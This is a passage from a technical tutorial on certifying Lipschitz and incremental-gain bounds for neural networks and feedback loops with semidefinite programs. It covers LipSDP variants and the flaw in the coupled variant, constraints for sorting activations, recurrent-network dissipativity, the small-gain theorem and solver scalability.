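We want to show that the network's Lipschitz constant is at most L. With ρ = L², this means ‖W₂Δz‖² − ρ‖Δx‖² ≤ 0 for every pair of inputs. LipSDP asks for something stronger, that

‖W₂Δz‖² − ρ‖Δx‖² + 2Δzᵀ T (W₁Δx − Δz) ≤ 0

for all vectors Δx and Δz whatsoever, including combinations that the network never produces. The left-hand side is a quadratic form in the stacked vector (Δx, Δz), so the requirement is the matrix inequality M(ρ, T) ≼ 0 with

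```
            |  −ρI       W₁ᵀT        |
M(ρ, T)  =  |                        |
            |  TW₁       W₂ᵀW₂ − 2T  |
```

To prove that this is enough, suppose M(ρ, T) ≼ 0 for some ρ and some diagonal T with no negative entries. The long inequality then holds for all vectors, including the differences Δx and Δz for any two inputs. Its last term is at least zero because of the slope restriction, so the other two terms must add up to zero or less. Hence ‖Δy‖² ≤ ρ‖Δx‖², and √ρ is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant.

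*A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) uses the control-theory name for this technique, the S-procedure. The S-procedure proves that one quadratic inequality follows from others by adding weighted copies of the known ones and showing that the total has the right sign everywhere. It can fail to prove a true bound, but it cannot prove a false one if its starting constraints are true.

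For general slope limits, the top left block becomes −ρI − 2αβW₁ᵀTW₁, and the two off-diagonal blocks are multiplied by α + β. The unknowns ρ and λ_i still enter the matrix linearly, so minimising ρ is an SDP, and unlike an attack, the solver cannot get stuck at a local optimum. The solver need not reach the exact minimum, because any pair (ρ, T) that satisfies the inequality is a valid certificate. Readers can check the returned ρ and T independently by computing the largest eigenvalue of M and confirming that it is not positive.

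### The ramp by hand

In the ramp network, W₁ is the column (1, 1)ᵀ and W₂ is the row (1, −1). Set T = I, so that both multipliers are 1, and try ρ = 1. The matrix is

```
      |  −1    1    1  |
M  =  |   1   −1   −1  |
      |   1   −1   −1  |
```

This matrix is minus the outer product of (1, −1, −1) with itself, so the quadratic form is −(Δx − Δz₁ − Δz₂)². This is never positive, so M ≼ 0, which certifies L = 1, the true constant. Every certified radius is therefore twice as large as with the product bound.

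For example, between x = 0.5 and x = 2, the input and the first hidden unit each change by 1.5 and the second hidden unit changes by 1, so the output changes by 0.5. The Lipschitz part of the inequality is 0.5² − 1.5² = −2. The first unit's constraint contributes 0 and the second's contributes 2 · 1 · (1.5 − 1) = 1. The total is −1, which agrees with −(1.5 − 1.5 − 1)².

The product bound was inflated because it allowed the two hidden units to change in opposite directions. The constraints rule this out because both units receive the same change Δx and the ReLU never reverses the sign of a change.

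The solver has to find good multipliers. With T = tI, the smallest ρ that works for the ramp is t when t is at least 1, and no ρ works when t is smaller. So t = 2 certifies only a bound of √2, and t = ½ gives no certificate.

For one hidden layer, LipSDP is never worse than the product bound. If t = ‖W₂‖², the square of the largest singular value of W₂, then the constraint term is at most t‖W₁Δx‖² − t‖Δz‖² by the identity for the slope restriction. Since ‖W₂Δz‖² is at most t‖Δz‖², the whole left-hand side is at most (‖W₂‖²‖W₁‖² − ρ)‖Δx‖². The left-hand side is therefore never positive when √ρ equals the product bound, and better multipliers can only lower the resulting bound.

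### Deeper networks and the number of multipliers

With more layers, each hidden layer contributes its own constraint term and its own diagonal matrix of multipliers. For two hidden layers and slopes between 0 and 1, the vector (Δx, Δz₁, Δz₂) now stacks the changes in the input and in the outputs of both layers, and the matrix is

```
      |  −ρI      W₁ᵀT₁     0            |
M  =  |  T₁W₁     −2T₁      W₂ᵀT₂        |
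      |  0        T₂W₂      W₃ᵀW₃ − 2T₂  |
```

Each further layer adds one more row and column of blocks. Fazlyab and colleagues write the general case compactly with two matrices, A and B. A applied to the stacked vector gives the changes in the inputs to all the activation functions, and B picks out the changes in their outputs. The condition is then

(A; B)ᵀ F(T) (A; B) + D(ρ) ≼ 0,

where (A; B) is A placed on top of B, and F(T) has the blocks −2αβT, (α + β)T, (α + β)T and −2T. D(ρ) has −ρI in its first diagonal block, W_KᵀW_K in its last, where W_K is the last weight matrix, and zeros elsewhere. The proof is the same as for one hidden layer.

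LipSDP comes in two valid variants that differ in how many multipliers the solver can choose. LipSDP-Neuron gives each hidden unit its own. LipSDP-Layer uses a single multiplier for each layer, which makes the problem smaller but the bound potentially looser. On the ramp they agree, because the best multipliers happen to be equal. A rescaled ramp shows the difference:

f(x) = ½ ReLU(2x) − 2 ReLU(x/2 − 1).

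This function rises with slope 1 from x = 0 to x = 2 and then stays at 2, so its Lipschitz constant is again 1, but the two hidden units now have different scales. The product bound is 4.25. With one multiplier for the whole layer, the best multiplier and the certified constant are both 2.125. With one multiplier per neuron, ¼ for the first and 4 for the second, LipSDP certifies 1. Scaling the units this way doesn't change the function, and separate multipliers can undo it.

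LipSDP-Layer solves a smaller problem than LipSDP-Neuron, but in Fazlyab and colleagues' tests with one hidden layer of 3,000 units it still took 473 seconds, compared with 735 for LipSDP-Neuron. For a network of 500 layers with 100 units each, they split the network into five-layer pieces, bounded each piece and multiplied the results. This took about 12 minutes with LipSDP-Neuron and 4 with LipSDP-Layer. Splitting brings back some of the product bound's looseness at every join, and later solvers reduce the need for it.

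The layers do not have to form a chain. Revay, Wang and Manchester (2020), in *Lipschitz-Bounded Equilibrium Networks*, treat networks whose hidden units can all depend on one another,

z = φ(Wz + Ux + b).

An ordinary deep network is the special case in which W passes values only from one layer to the next. In general such an equation could have no solution z or several, so a Lipschitz bound first needs a guarantee that the output is well defined. Revay and colleagues show that one exists if some diagonal Λ with positive entries makes every eigenvalue of 2Λ − ΛW − WᵀΛ positive. The uniqueness half of the proof uses the same constraints. Two solutions for the same x would satisfy Δv = WΔz, and the weighted slope restriction would then read

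−Δzᵀ(2Λ − ΛW − WᵀΛ)Δz ≥ 0,

which is possible only if Δz = 0. With terms for the input and output added, a similar inequality bounds the Lipschitz constant.

### The error in the coupled variant

The 2019 paper presented a third variant, LipSDP-Network, as the most accurate. This variant also allowed multipliers that couple pairs of neurons, so T could include non-diagonal terms of the form λ_ij(e_i − e_j)(e_i − e_j)ᵀ, where e_i is the vector with 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. LipSDP-Network is wrong, and its "bounds" can be far below the true Lipschitz constant.

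A coupling term amounts to the claim that, for any two neurons i and j in the network,

(Δv_i − Δv_j)(Δz_i − Δz_j) ≥ (Δz_i − Δz_j)².

The claim looks plausible because all neurons use the same activation function. The claim is true if we drop the Δs and compare the two neurons' values at a single network input, since v_i and v_j are then two points on the same graph. *Exponential Stability Analysis via Integral Quadratic Constraints* (2017) proves a closely related inequality for a repeated function of this kind. It also notes that the inequality generally fails if the functions differ between units, in which case the multipliers must be diagonal.

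In a Lipschitz proof, the functions from Δv_i to Δz_i do differ between neurons. Revay and colleagues explain that each Δz_i depends on where neuron i started as well as on Δv_i. Suppose one ReLU starts at v = 1 and another at v = −1, and both inputs rise by 0.5. The first output rises by 0.5 and the second doesn't change. The 2019 proof shifted the activation function to each neuron's starting point, then applied a lemma that requires the shifted functions to be identical.

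Pauli and colleagues disproved the claim with two ReLU neurons. The input to the first moves from −1.5 to 0 and the input to the second from 0 to 1, so the outputs change by 0 and 1. The coupled inequality then requires (1.5 − 1)(0 − 1) ≥ 1, or −0.5 ≥ 1. In matrix form the quantity that should be at least zero is −3. (The paper prints −2, but only the sign matters.)

They also built a network for which the final "bound" is useless. It has two tanh units and computes

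f(x) = tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1) − 0.5,

which stays within 0.0843 of the cosine between −π/2 and π/2. Pauli and colleagues put its Lipschitz constant at about 1, and computing the steepest slope directly gives 0.93. Yet with T = (e₁ − e₂)(e₁ − e₂)ᵀ the matrix inequality holds for every positive ρ, however small. The valid version with T = I certifies a constant of 1 for this network.

The ramp fails in the same way, and there the calculation is short. The coupling matrix is

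```
      |   1   −1  |
T  =  |           |
      |  −1    1  |
```

Both hidden units of the ramp receive the same change, so W₁ᵀT = 0 and the off-diagonal blocks of M vanish. W₂ᵀW₂ equals T, so the lower right block is T − 2T = −T, which has no positive eigenvalues. The top left block is −ρ, so the inequality holds for any positive ρ. The coupled variant therefore wrongly certifies a constant arbitrarily close to zero for a function with slope 1.

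In their 2019 paper, Fazlyab and colleagues reported that the coupled variant's results nearly matched a simple lower estimate, the largest singular value of the product of all the weight matrices, and took this as a sign of accuracy. But for the ramp, that product is 1 − 1 = 0, which also matches the false bound, so such agreement doesn't show that a bound is valid. Comparing actual pairs of inputs, as an attack does, would have been a better test. On the ramp, the pair 0.2 and 0.8 alone refutes any bound below 1.

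The error does not affect LipSDP-Neuron or LipSDP-Layer, which use diagonal multipliers and account for most of the paper's experiments. The corrected, diagonal version is now standard, and it is the only one Luo and colleagues state in their 2026 review. From here on, LipSDP means that version. *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations* (2024) shows that other multipliers are also valid for the ReLU, but any additional constraint needs its own proof that it holds for differences between inputs.

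### What a global bound covers

The matrix M contains weights, multipliers and ρ, but no images or biases. The certified constant therefore doesn't depend on the choice of test images, and it applies to every pair of inputs the network could receive, including pixel values that no camera would produce.

Because the biases cancel, LipSDP gives the same bound to every network with the same weights, so the bound can be loose for some of them. Without the bias in its second unit, for example, the ramp becomes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), which is zero everywhere. The true Lipschitz constant is then 0, but LipSDP still returns 1, because the same matrix inequality must also give a valid bound for the original ramp, whose constant is 1.

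Hashemi and colleagues recover some of this lost information by restricting the inputs to a region. They compute a range for the input v of every neuron over that region, and the biases affect the bound through these ranges. If v stays positive, the ReLU has a slope of 1, so α = β = 1, and if v stays negative, both limits are 0. Only neurons whose range includes both signs keep the full interval from 0 to 1. Exact ranges would take too much computation, so the method uses boxes guaranteed to contain them. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) likewise allows each neuron its own slope limits. The result is a local bound, valid only for pairs of inputs within the region.

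For the ramp at x = 3, the global constant certified a radius of only 0.5. If inputs are restricted to values between 1 and 5, both ReLUs have slope 1 and their contributions cancel, so the local bound is 0 and no change within that region can alter the output. The certified radius is therefore 2, the distance from x = 3 to the edge of the region, compared with a true distance of 2.5.

Hashemi and colleagues also generalize the Lipschitz condition. The part of the matrix that encodes ‖Δy‖² ≤ ρ‖Δx‖² can instead encode any other quadratic inequality between changes in the input and changes in the output. The method can then certify, for example, that a network is invertible or that a physical system controlled by a network returns to its resting point.

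### Activation functions that sort

LipSDP as described so far needs an activation function that acts on each entry separately. Some networks built to have small Lipschitz constants use activation functions that mix entries. MaxMin divides a layer's entries into pairs and puts the larger entry of each pair first, and GroupSort sorts larger groups. Luo and colleagues explain that sorting is attractive because it only rearranges the entries and so preserves the gradient's length. A ReLU instead blocks the gradient wherever its input is negative, which limits what a network with tightly bounded weights can represent.

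Sorting has no slope limit for each neuron. If the input to a MaxMin pair changes from (0, 1) to (0, 2), its first entry stays the same while the first entry of the output rises from 1 to 2, which no finite β allows. The constraints in LipSDP therefore do not apply to sorting, though the product bound still does because sorting never increases the l2 distance between two vectors.

One workaround is to build MaxMin from ReLUs:

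max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and min(x₁, x₂) = x₂ − ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

*Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (Pauli, Havens and colleagues, 2024) shows that LipSDP then gives ρ = 2 for a single MaxMin pair, which is a bound of √2, while the true constant is 1. The bound is loose because the two ReLUs' separate constraints allow both to be active at once, although exactly one is active when x₁ and x₂ differ. With both active, the formulas would return (x₁, x₁), so a change in x₁ would appear in both outputs and its norm would grow by a factor of √2.

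Pauli and colleagues therefore derived constraints directly from what sorting does. It never increases the distance between two vectors, and it leaves the sum of each group unchanged. For each group, with Δv and Δz now the changes in its input and output vectors, this means

‖Δv‖² − ‖Δz‖² ≥ 0 and sum(Δv) = sum(Δz).

The inequality gets a multiplier λ ≥ 0, as before. The equality gives quadratic terms that are always zero, such as (sum Δv)² − (sum Δz)², so their multipliers may have either sign. The Householder activation, which is related to MaxMin, uses a plane that can be learned in training. It leaves a vector x unchanged if x lies on one side of the plane and reflects it across the plane otherwise. A reflection changes only the component perpendicular to the plane, so the component parallel to the plane replaces the sum in the equality.

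For one hidden layer the matrix inequality splits into two separate conditions,

W₂ᵀW₂ ≼ T and W₁ᵀTW₁ ≼ ρI,

where A ≼ B means A − B ≼ 0. For GroupSort, T has a block λI + γ11ᵀ for each group, with 1 standing for a column of ones and γ for the multiplier on the sum. If T is a multiple of the identity, the best ρ is exactly the square of the product bound. All the improvement has to come from different multipliers for different groups and from the sum terms.

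We can see how much the sum terms can contribute by keeping the ramp's weights and replacing its ReLUs with one MaxMin pair. The hidden values are x and x − 1, and the output is the larger minus the smaller, which is always 1. The true Lipschitz constant is therefore 0, but the product bound is still 2. With λ = 2 and γ = 0, the new constraints also give 2. With λ = 2 and γ = −1, T has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). This T equals W₂ᵀW₂, and W₁ᵀTW₁ is zero, so the certified constant can be arbitrarily close to zero. The same coupling matrix gave a false result for ReLUs, but it is valid for MaxMin because the gap between the two sorted values is |v₁ − v₂|, which never changes by more than v₁ − v₂ does.

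Pauli and colleagues tested the new constraints on MaxMin networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. They compared the certified bounds with a lower bound, the largest gradient norm at 200,000 random inputs. These are some of their results in the l2 norm:

| Layers × units per layer | Lower bound from samples | New constraints | MaxMin rewritten as ReLUs | Product bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
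| 2 × 16 | 21.0 | 22.6 | 23.9 | 23.5 |
| 5 × 64 | 232 | 387 | 623 | 521 |
| 8 × 32 | 113 | 401 | 1,079 | 780 |
| 18 × 64 | 524 | 22,842 | not reported | 84,384 |

The new constraints give a tighter bound than the product bound in all four networks. The ReLU version gives a looser one in the three networks with reported ReLU results, so a bound from an SDP with poorly suited constraints can be looser than one from a much simpler calculation. Even with the new constraints, the bound grows quickly with depth. At 18 layers the certified value is about 44 times the sampled one, and the true constant could lie anywhere between them.

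An l2 bound becomes a bound for l∞ perturbations when multiplied by the square root of the number of inputs, which is 28 for these 784-pixel images. For the smallest network, this conversion gives 633, while an SDP set up for the l∞ norm from the start gives 203 with the new constraints, for the score of a single class. The advantage over the ReLU version is less consistent in the l∞ norm, where the ReLU version gave slightly lower bounds for two of the two-layer networks.

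## Stability of recurrent networks and feedback loops

Recurrent networks process a sequence, such as sensor readings or sound samples, and carry information from one step to the next. A small change to an early input can affect every later output. In a feedback loop, the outputs also influence later inputs, as when a network steers a robot and then receives the robot's new position. If small changes grow even slightly at each step, no finite Lipschitz constant covers sequences of every length.

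### Gain, stored energy and supply

Write u(k) for the input at step k and y(k) for the output. The l2 norm of a whole signal adds up the squares over time:

‖u‖ = √(‖u(0)‖² + ‖u(1)‖² + ‖u(2)‖² + …).

A system has finite l2 gain if there is a number γ such that, when the system starts from the zero state, its output y satisfies ‖y‖ ≤ γ‖u‖ for every input signal u of finite norm. The incremental gain bounds the difference between the outputs of two runs with the same initial state: ‖Δy‖ ≤ γ‖Δu‖ for every pair of input signals, where Δu is the difference between the inputs.

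Nobody can check infinitely many sequences one by one, so control engineers reduce the problem to a condition on a single step. Let x(k) be the state, the list of numbers that the system remembers. A storage function V(x) assigns each state a number that is never negative and is zero at rest, like stored energy. A supply rate s(u, y) limits how much energy may enter in one step. The system is dissipative if

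V(x(k+1)) − V(x(k)) ≤ s(u(k), y(k))

at every step. When we add these inequalities over K steps, the intermediate values of V cancel and leave

V(x(K)) − V(x(0)) ≤ s(u(0), y(0)) + … + s(u(K−1), y(K−1)).

The choice of supply rate determines what the inequality proves. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak, 2026) gives two typical supply rates. With s = γ²‖u‖² − ‖y‖², a run that starts from zero storage must satisfy Σ‖y‖² ≤ γ²Σ‖u‖², so its gain is at most γ. With s = uᵀy, the property is passivity, meaning the system cannot give out more energy than it has received. In a circuit with voltage as input and current as output, uᵀy is electrical power, and any circuit of resistors, capacitors and inductors is passive.

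For incremental versions, the storage depends on the difference Δx between two runs, and the supply rate on Δu and Δy. A feed-forward network has no state, so its storage is always zero and the gain condition shrinks to

0 ≤ γ²‖Δu‖² − ‖Δy‖².

This is the Lipschitz condition with L = γ. A Lipschitz bound is therefore an incremental gain bound for a memoryless system. A network applied separately to each element of a sequence has an incremental gain equal to its Lipschitz constant.

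### The dissipation inequality for a recurrent network

A basic recurrent network updates a hidden state h by

h(k+1) = φ(W h(k) + U u(k) + b), y(k) = C h(k),

where φ again has slopes between 0 and 1. Take two runs and let Δz be the difference in the new hidden states, so Δz = Δh(k+1). The input to the activation functions changes by Δv = WΔh + UΔu, and the incremental quadratic constraints from LipSDP apply without change:

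2Δzᵀ T (WΔh + UΔu − Δz) ≥ 0

for any diagonal matrix T of multipliers that are not negative. For the storage, choose V = ΔhᵀPΔh with a symmetric matrix P that has no negative eigenvalues. With ρ = γ², the condition is then

ΔzᵀPΔz − ΔhᵀPΔh + ‖CΔh‖² − ρ‖Δu‖² + 2Δzᵀ T (WΔh + UΔu − Δz) ≤ 0

for all vectors Δh, Δu and Δz. As a matrix inequality in the stacked vector (Δh, Δu, Δz), it reads

```
|  CᵀC − P    0       WᵀT     |
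|  0          −ρI     UᵀT     |   ≼  0
|  TW         TU      P − 2T  |
```

Minimising ρ is again a semidefinite program. As in the LipSDP proof, the constraint term drops out, leaving the dissipation inequality for an incremental gain of γ. The size of the matrix does not depend on the sequence length. The alternative is to unroll the recurrence into a feed-forward network with one layer per step, but then the matrix grows with the sequence length, and the bound holds only for that length.

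A network with one hidden unit shows the inequality at work:

h(k+1) = φ(0.5 h(k) + u(k)), y(k) = h(k).

Take the storage V = 2(Δh)², a multiplier of 2 and ρ = 4. The left-hand side becomes

−(Δh − Δz)² − (2Δu − Δz)²,

which is never positive. Adding up the steps for two runs with the same start gives Σ(Δh)² ≤ 4Σ(Δu)², so the incremental gain is at most 2.

This bound is exact for a ReLU. While the inputs stay positive, the network computes h(k+1) = 0.5h(k) + u(k). If two such inputs differ by a constant amount, the difference between their hidden states approaches twice that amount, and the ratio of the norms of these differences approaches 2 as the sequence gets longer. If the recurrent weight were 1 instead of 0.5, the network would keep adding up its positive inputs, and no finite bound would exist.

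If the two runs start from different hidden states, the inequality still holds with the initial storage added to the right-hand side. When the inputs are equal, the storage falls by at least half at each step, so the effect of the different starting states gradually fades.

### Certifying the gain from zero

*A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations* uses a similar inequality to bound ordinary gain, with the values of the signals in place of differences between two runs. The inequality applies to a linear system with ReLUs in a feedback path, a form that includes recurrent ReLU networks. A solution with strict inequality bounds the gain and proves that, without input, the state converges to zero from any starting point. This result doesn't bound the distance between two runs that are both far from zero.

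Constraints on a ReLU's values can be stronger than constraints on differences between values. For an input v, a ReLU φ returns either 0 or v, so φ(v)(v − φ(v)) is always zero and its multiplier can have either sign. ReLU outputs are also never negative, so the product of any two is at least zero. Neither fact holds for differences. For example, one unit's output can rise while another's falls, which makes the product of the two changes negative.

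The paper derives every quadratic constraint that a layer of ReLUs satisfies, and proves that only one other function satisfies them all, the mirror image −ReLU(−v). Its numerical example has four states and four ReLUs, and a factor α scales the ReLUs' effect. At α = 0 the ReLUs have no effect and the gain is 39.8. All the previously known constraints combined fail to prove stability from α = 0.699 upwards, while the complete set proves it up to about 1.10, though the system may still be stable beyond that.

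For this example the extra computation is modest, at 22.1 seconds against 17.5 for twenty values of α. But the complete set needs 2ⁿ conditions for n ReLUs, which is 16 here and more than a million for twenty units. The complete incremental set, which applies to differences between pairs of inputs, needs 4ⁿ. On a feed-forward network with three ReLUs, it lowered the LipSDP bound from 1.2528 to 1.1817, and the largest ratio of output change to input change among ten million random input pairs was also 1.1817.

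### The small-gain theorem

Connecting two systems in a loop can make each amplify the other's output. Let P be the plant, the physical system under control, and C the controller, which may be a neural network. Each receives the other's output plus an outside disturbance:

e₁ = d₁ + C(e₂) and e₂ = d₂ + P(e₁).

The small-gain theorem gives a condition for the loop to be stable. George Zames published stability conditions based on loop gain in 1966. The incremental version assumes that P and C have finite incremental gains γ_P and γ_C, that their outputs depend only on present and past inputs, and that the loop equations have exactly one solution for every pair of disturbances. If γ_P γ_C < 1, the whole loop has a finite incremental gain.

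The proof takes a few lines. For two runs from the same initial states, the triangle inequality gives

‖Δe₁‖ ≤ ‖Δd₁‖ + γ_C‖Δe₂‖ and ‖Δe₂‖ ≤ ‖Δd₂‖ + γ_P‖Δe₁‖.

Substituting the second into the first and rearranging,

(1 − γ_P γ_C)‖Δe₁‖ ≤ ‖Δd₁‖ + γ_C‖Δd₂‖.

When the bracket is positive, we can divide by it. To ensure ‖Δe₁‖ is finite, we first sum over a fixed number of steps and then let that number grow. The same argument without the Δs proves the theorem for ordinary gain.

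Now use the ramp network as the controller, with a plant of incremental gain 0.6. The product bound for the ramp is 2, so the loop gain comes out at 1.2, and the theorem gives no conclusion. The matrix inequality certified a Lipschitz constant of 1, which lowers the loop gain to 0.6 and proves stability. It also limits the effect of disturbances, since dividing by 1 − 0.6 gives

‖Δe₁‖ ≤ 2.5(‖Δd₁‖ + ‖Δd₂‖).

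No theorem could prove this loop stable from the product bound alone, because a controller that doubles its input also has a Lipschitz constant of 2. If the plant multiplies its input by 0.6 and delivers the result one step later, each trip around the loop with that controller multiplies the signal by 1.2, so the signal grows without limit.

### What loop gain ignores

Small-gain reasoning uses only the sizes of signals. It takes no account of whether the feedback pushes in the same direction as a disturbance or against it. Consider the plant

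x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + e(k)

with output x(k). Its gain is 2, by the same calculation as for the recurrent network. With the ramp f as controller the loop gain is 2, so the theorem gives no conclusion whichever way we connect them.

If the controller's output is added, e = f(x), the loop is unstable in the incremental sense. A run that starts at x = 0 stays there. A run that starts at 0.01 grows by a factor of 1.5 per step until it passes 1, then settles towards 2. If the controller's output is subtracted, e = −f(x), write Δz for the change in f(x). The difference between two runs then satisfies

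(0.5Δx − Δz)² = ¼(Δx)² − Δz(Δx − Δz) ≤ ¼(Δx)²,

because the slope restriction makes Δz(Δx − Δz) at least zero. The difference at least halves at every step, so this loop is stable despite a loop gain of 2.

The proof uses the same quadratic constraint as LipSDP but keeps the sign of Δz relative to Δx. The Lipschitz constant alone establishes only that |Δz| ≤ |Δx|, which also permits Δz = −Δx, and then subtraction becomes addition.

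Passivity is another way to use the sign. Suppose two passive systems are in a loop with no outside disturbance, so that u₁ = −y₂ and u₂ = y₁. Their supply rates add up to

u₁ᵀy₁ + u₂ᵀy₂ = −y₂ᵀy₁ + y₁ᵀy₂ = 0.

The total stored energy therefore can't rise, however large the two gains are.

Such arguments depend on timing, which engineers describe as phase. A pure delay has a gain of 1, but a correction that arrives late may push in the wrong direction. If we delay the controller's output in the stable loop above by two more steps and add a constant disturbance of 0.75, the loop can rest at x = 0.5, but a small deviation turns into an oscillation that grows by about 8% per step until the state leaves the sloping part of the ramp. A loop gain below 1 rules this out for any delay, so the loop with gain 0.6 would remain stable even if its controller were slow. The small-gain condition is therefore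 useful when the sign and timing are unknown, but stricter than necessary otherwise.

The small-gain theorem does not help with a plant that is unstable by itself, because such a plant has no finite gain. Controllers are often built to stabilise such plants.

### Neural controllers with dissipativity guarantees

Suppose the state of a plant changes at the rate x + u, where u is the control input. Without control, any nonzero state grows exponentially. With the storage V = x²/2, the stored energy changes at the rate x² + xu. This is never more than the supply rate

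w(x, u) = 3x² + 3xu + ½u²,

because the difference between them is ½(2x + u)². A controller can now choose the u that makes the supply rate smallest, which is u = −3x. The supply rate is then −1.5x², so the stored energy falls whenever x is not zero, and the state returns to zero.

Wang, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Controllers with Optimality and Stability Guarantees Using Input-Output Dissipativity*, build controllers this way for nonlinear plants. Neural networks learn the storage function and the coefficients of a quadratic supply rate, which may vary with the state. A formula gives the controller that minimises this supply rate. A solver for logical and arithmetic conditions checks the required inequalities over the whole region of states. When it finds a violation, it returns the offending point for further training, and this repeats until no violation remains.

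The resulting controller also stabilises any other plant that satisfies the same dissipation inequality. Wang and colleagues prove that the controller minimises a cost accumulated over unlimited time, but the learned functions define that cost. Training only steers this cost towards the one a user wants, so the proof does not show that the controller is optimal for the user's objective.

Real plants also have disturbances and parts that nobody can model exactly. Junnarkar and colleagues represent the unknown part by a quadratic constraint, for example a limit on its gain. For every disturbance up to a set size, they require that a state starting in the certified region stays there and that the dissipation inequality holds throughout the region. They train the controller and the storage function together. Projected gradient descent, the standard attack on classifiers, searches for states,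 disturbances and uncertainties that together violate these conditions, and training then corrects the violations.

The proof uses α,β-CROWN, a verification program that splits the region into smaller boxes and computes a guaranteed bound on each. The program can prove only strict inequalities, but the conditions hold with equality at the resting point, so the check leaves out a tiny neighbourhood around that point.

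For comparison, they derived a method based on a matrix inequality, which replaces the known nonlinear parts of the system with quadratic constraints as well. Their own method certified regions up to 78 times larger. Part of the improvement may come from the storage function, which is a neural network in their method and a plain quadratic in the comparison. Their method still uses the matrix inequality to obtain the initial controller and storage function.

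### Classifier layers as dissipative systems

Rahnama, Nguyen and Raff (2019), in *Robust Design of Deep Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks*, applied dissipativity to ordinary image classifiers, which have no memory or feedback. They treat the layers as a chain of systems, each feeding the next. The paper drops a restriction in their earlier workshop paper, *Connecting Lyapunov Control Theory to Adversarial Attacks* (2019), which claimed a guarantee only for perturbations that shift every input entry by the same amount, such as a uniform change in brightness.

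For changes Δu in a layer's input and Δy in its output, they require

ΔuᵀΔy − δ‖Δy‖² − ν‖Δu‖² ≥ 0,

where δ and ν are design parameters with δν ≤ ¼. If δ is positive and ν is not negative, the layer's Lipschitz constant is at most 1/δ. For a single number this is the slope restriction again. Slopes between a and b correspond to δ = 1/(a + b) and ν = ab/(a + b), so a positive ν demands a minimum slope as well as a maximum.

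The design method has a condition for each layer and one for the chain. Layer l must satisfy

‖W_l‖ ≤ 1/δ_l² + 2|ν_l|/δ_l,

which training enforces by penalising large singular values. For a network of three layers, the chain condition is that the matrix

```
|  ν₁ − ν     −½          0           ½       |
|  −½         δ₁ + ν₂     −½          0       |
|  0          −½          δ₂ + ν₃     −½      |
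|  ½          0           −½          δ₃ − δ  |
```

has only positive eigenvalues. The whole network should then satisfy the same kind of inequality with parameters δ and ν, and its output should change by at most √(1/δ² + 2ν/δ) times the change in its input.

The chain condition is sound, because adding the layers' inequalities gives the network's inequality. The layer condition, however, does not guarantee the layer's inequality. Its proof makes an upper bound on the inequality's left-hand side positive, which does not make the left-hand side itself positive. A layer with all weights zero meets the condition but violates the inequality for any positive ν, since its output never changes. The trained networks have the same problem. One of them passes 784 pixels to a first layer of 50 units, so some changes to the image leave all 50 units unchanged, and no choice of weights can satisfy the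 inequality with a positive ν.

The worked example in the paper also fails the chain condition. The first two diagonal entries of its matrix are 0.03 and 1.24, and the off-diagonal entries between them are −½. For all the eigenvalues to be positive, the product of the two diagonal entries would have to exceed ¼, but it is about 0.037.

The experiments also contradict the claimed bound. For δ = 0.89 and ν = 0.28, the formula limits the output change to 1.38 times the input change, or 0.138 for a perturbation of l2 length 0.1. Under a PGD attack of that strength, Rahnama and colleagues measured an average output change of 0.244. They report that this is within a bound of 0.435, but they got that number by taking the square root of the attack strength as well as the constant. If the strength is an l2 length, as they state, the bound is 0.138 and the measured change exceeds it.

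The accuracy figures are attack results and don't depend on the proof. On CIFAR-10, under a 100-step PGD attack of l2 radius 0.4, an ordinary version of AlexNet kept 36.7% accuracy, while versions with layer limits kept between 41.5% and 51.0%. With adversarial training added, the ordinary network kept 57.3% and the limited networks kept between 62.6% and 64.3%. At radius 0.1, the limits made almost no difference. For a larger network on ImageNet, the best setting reached 38% at radius 0.4, compared with 34% for ordinary training, but only under a single-step attack.

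Accuracy under a second attack, the Carlini and Wagner method, depended heavily on the attacker's settings. With one choice of settings, one of the regularised CIFAR-10 networks had 33.5% accuracy and the ordinary network had 26.5%. With a learning rate ten times smaller and a different starting constant, they had 75.5% and 71.7%. The regularised network did better both times, so the limits on singular values probably help in practice.

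Those limits do give a valid guarantee through the product bound. In the digit classifier with δ = 0.89, the limit for each of the three layers is 1.83. If training keeps every layer's largest singular value at or below this limit, the network's Lipschitz constant is at most 1.83³, or about 6.1. A perturbation of length 0.1 can then change the output by at most about 0.61, which is consistent with the measured change of 0.244.

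## Computing the bound for large networks

The matrix we used to certify the ramp network had three rows and two multipliers, so we could check it by hand, but an image classifier can need one with tens of thousands of rows. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Scalability and Memory Efficiency of Semidefinite Programs for Lipschitz Constant* that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for every network. The practical aim is to compute a valid upper bound well below the product bound in minutes or hours.

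### What makes the semidefinite program expensive

The LipSDP matrix has one row for each input and one for each hidden unit, and the solver must find one multiplier per hidden unit. Standard solvers use interior-point methods, which approach the optimum from inside the permitted region. Each step factorises dense matrices of about this size. The work for this grows with the cube of the number of rows, so ten times as many rows means about a thousand times as much work per step. The number of steps grows slowly, roughly with log(1/ε) for an error of ε. The total computation is polynomial in both width and depth, but it is still impractical for even fairly small image classifiers.

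Memory often runs out first. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the commercial interior-point solver MOSEK took 55 seconds for a matrix with 1,041 rows and 649 seconds for a network with two hidden layers of 512 units. For a matrix with 4,021 rows, it ran out of memory on a server with 528 GB. That matrix would fill only about 130 MB, so the solver's working data took up nearly all of the memory.

Using a single multiplier per layer reduces the number of unknowns but leaves the matrix the same size. This helps explain why it cut computation time by only about a third on the 3,000-unit network in the 2019 LipSDP experiments. Larger reductions require smaller matrices or a different kind of solver.

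### Splitting the network or the matrix

The simplest remedy is to cut the network into parts and multiply their bounds. In 2019, Fazlyab and colleagues used five-layer parts to handle a network with 50,000 hidden neurons in about 12 minutes. With more cuts, the result gets closer to the product bound. Cutting the ramp network between its two weight matrices gives a bound of 2 again.

The 2019 network was very deep but only 100 units wide. A convolutional layer in an image classifier can have tens of thousands of outputs, and cutting between layers does not make any single layer smaller.

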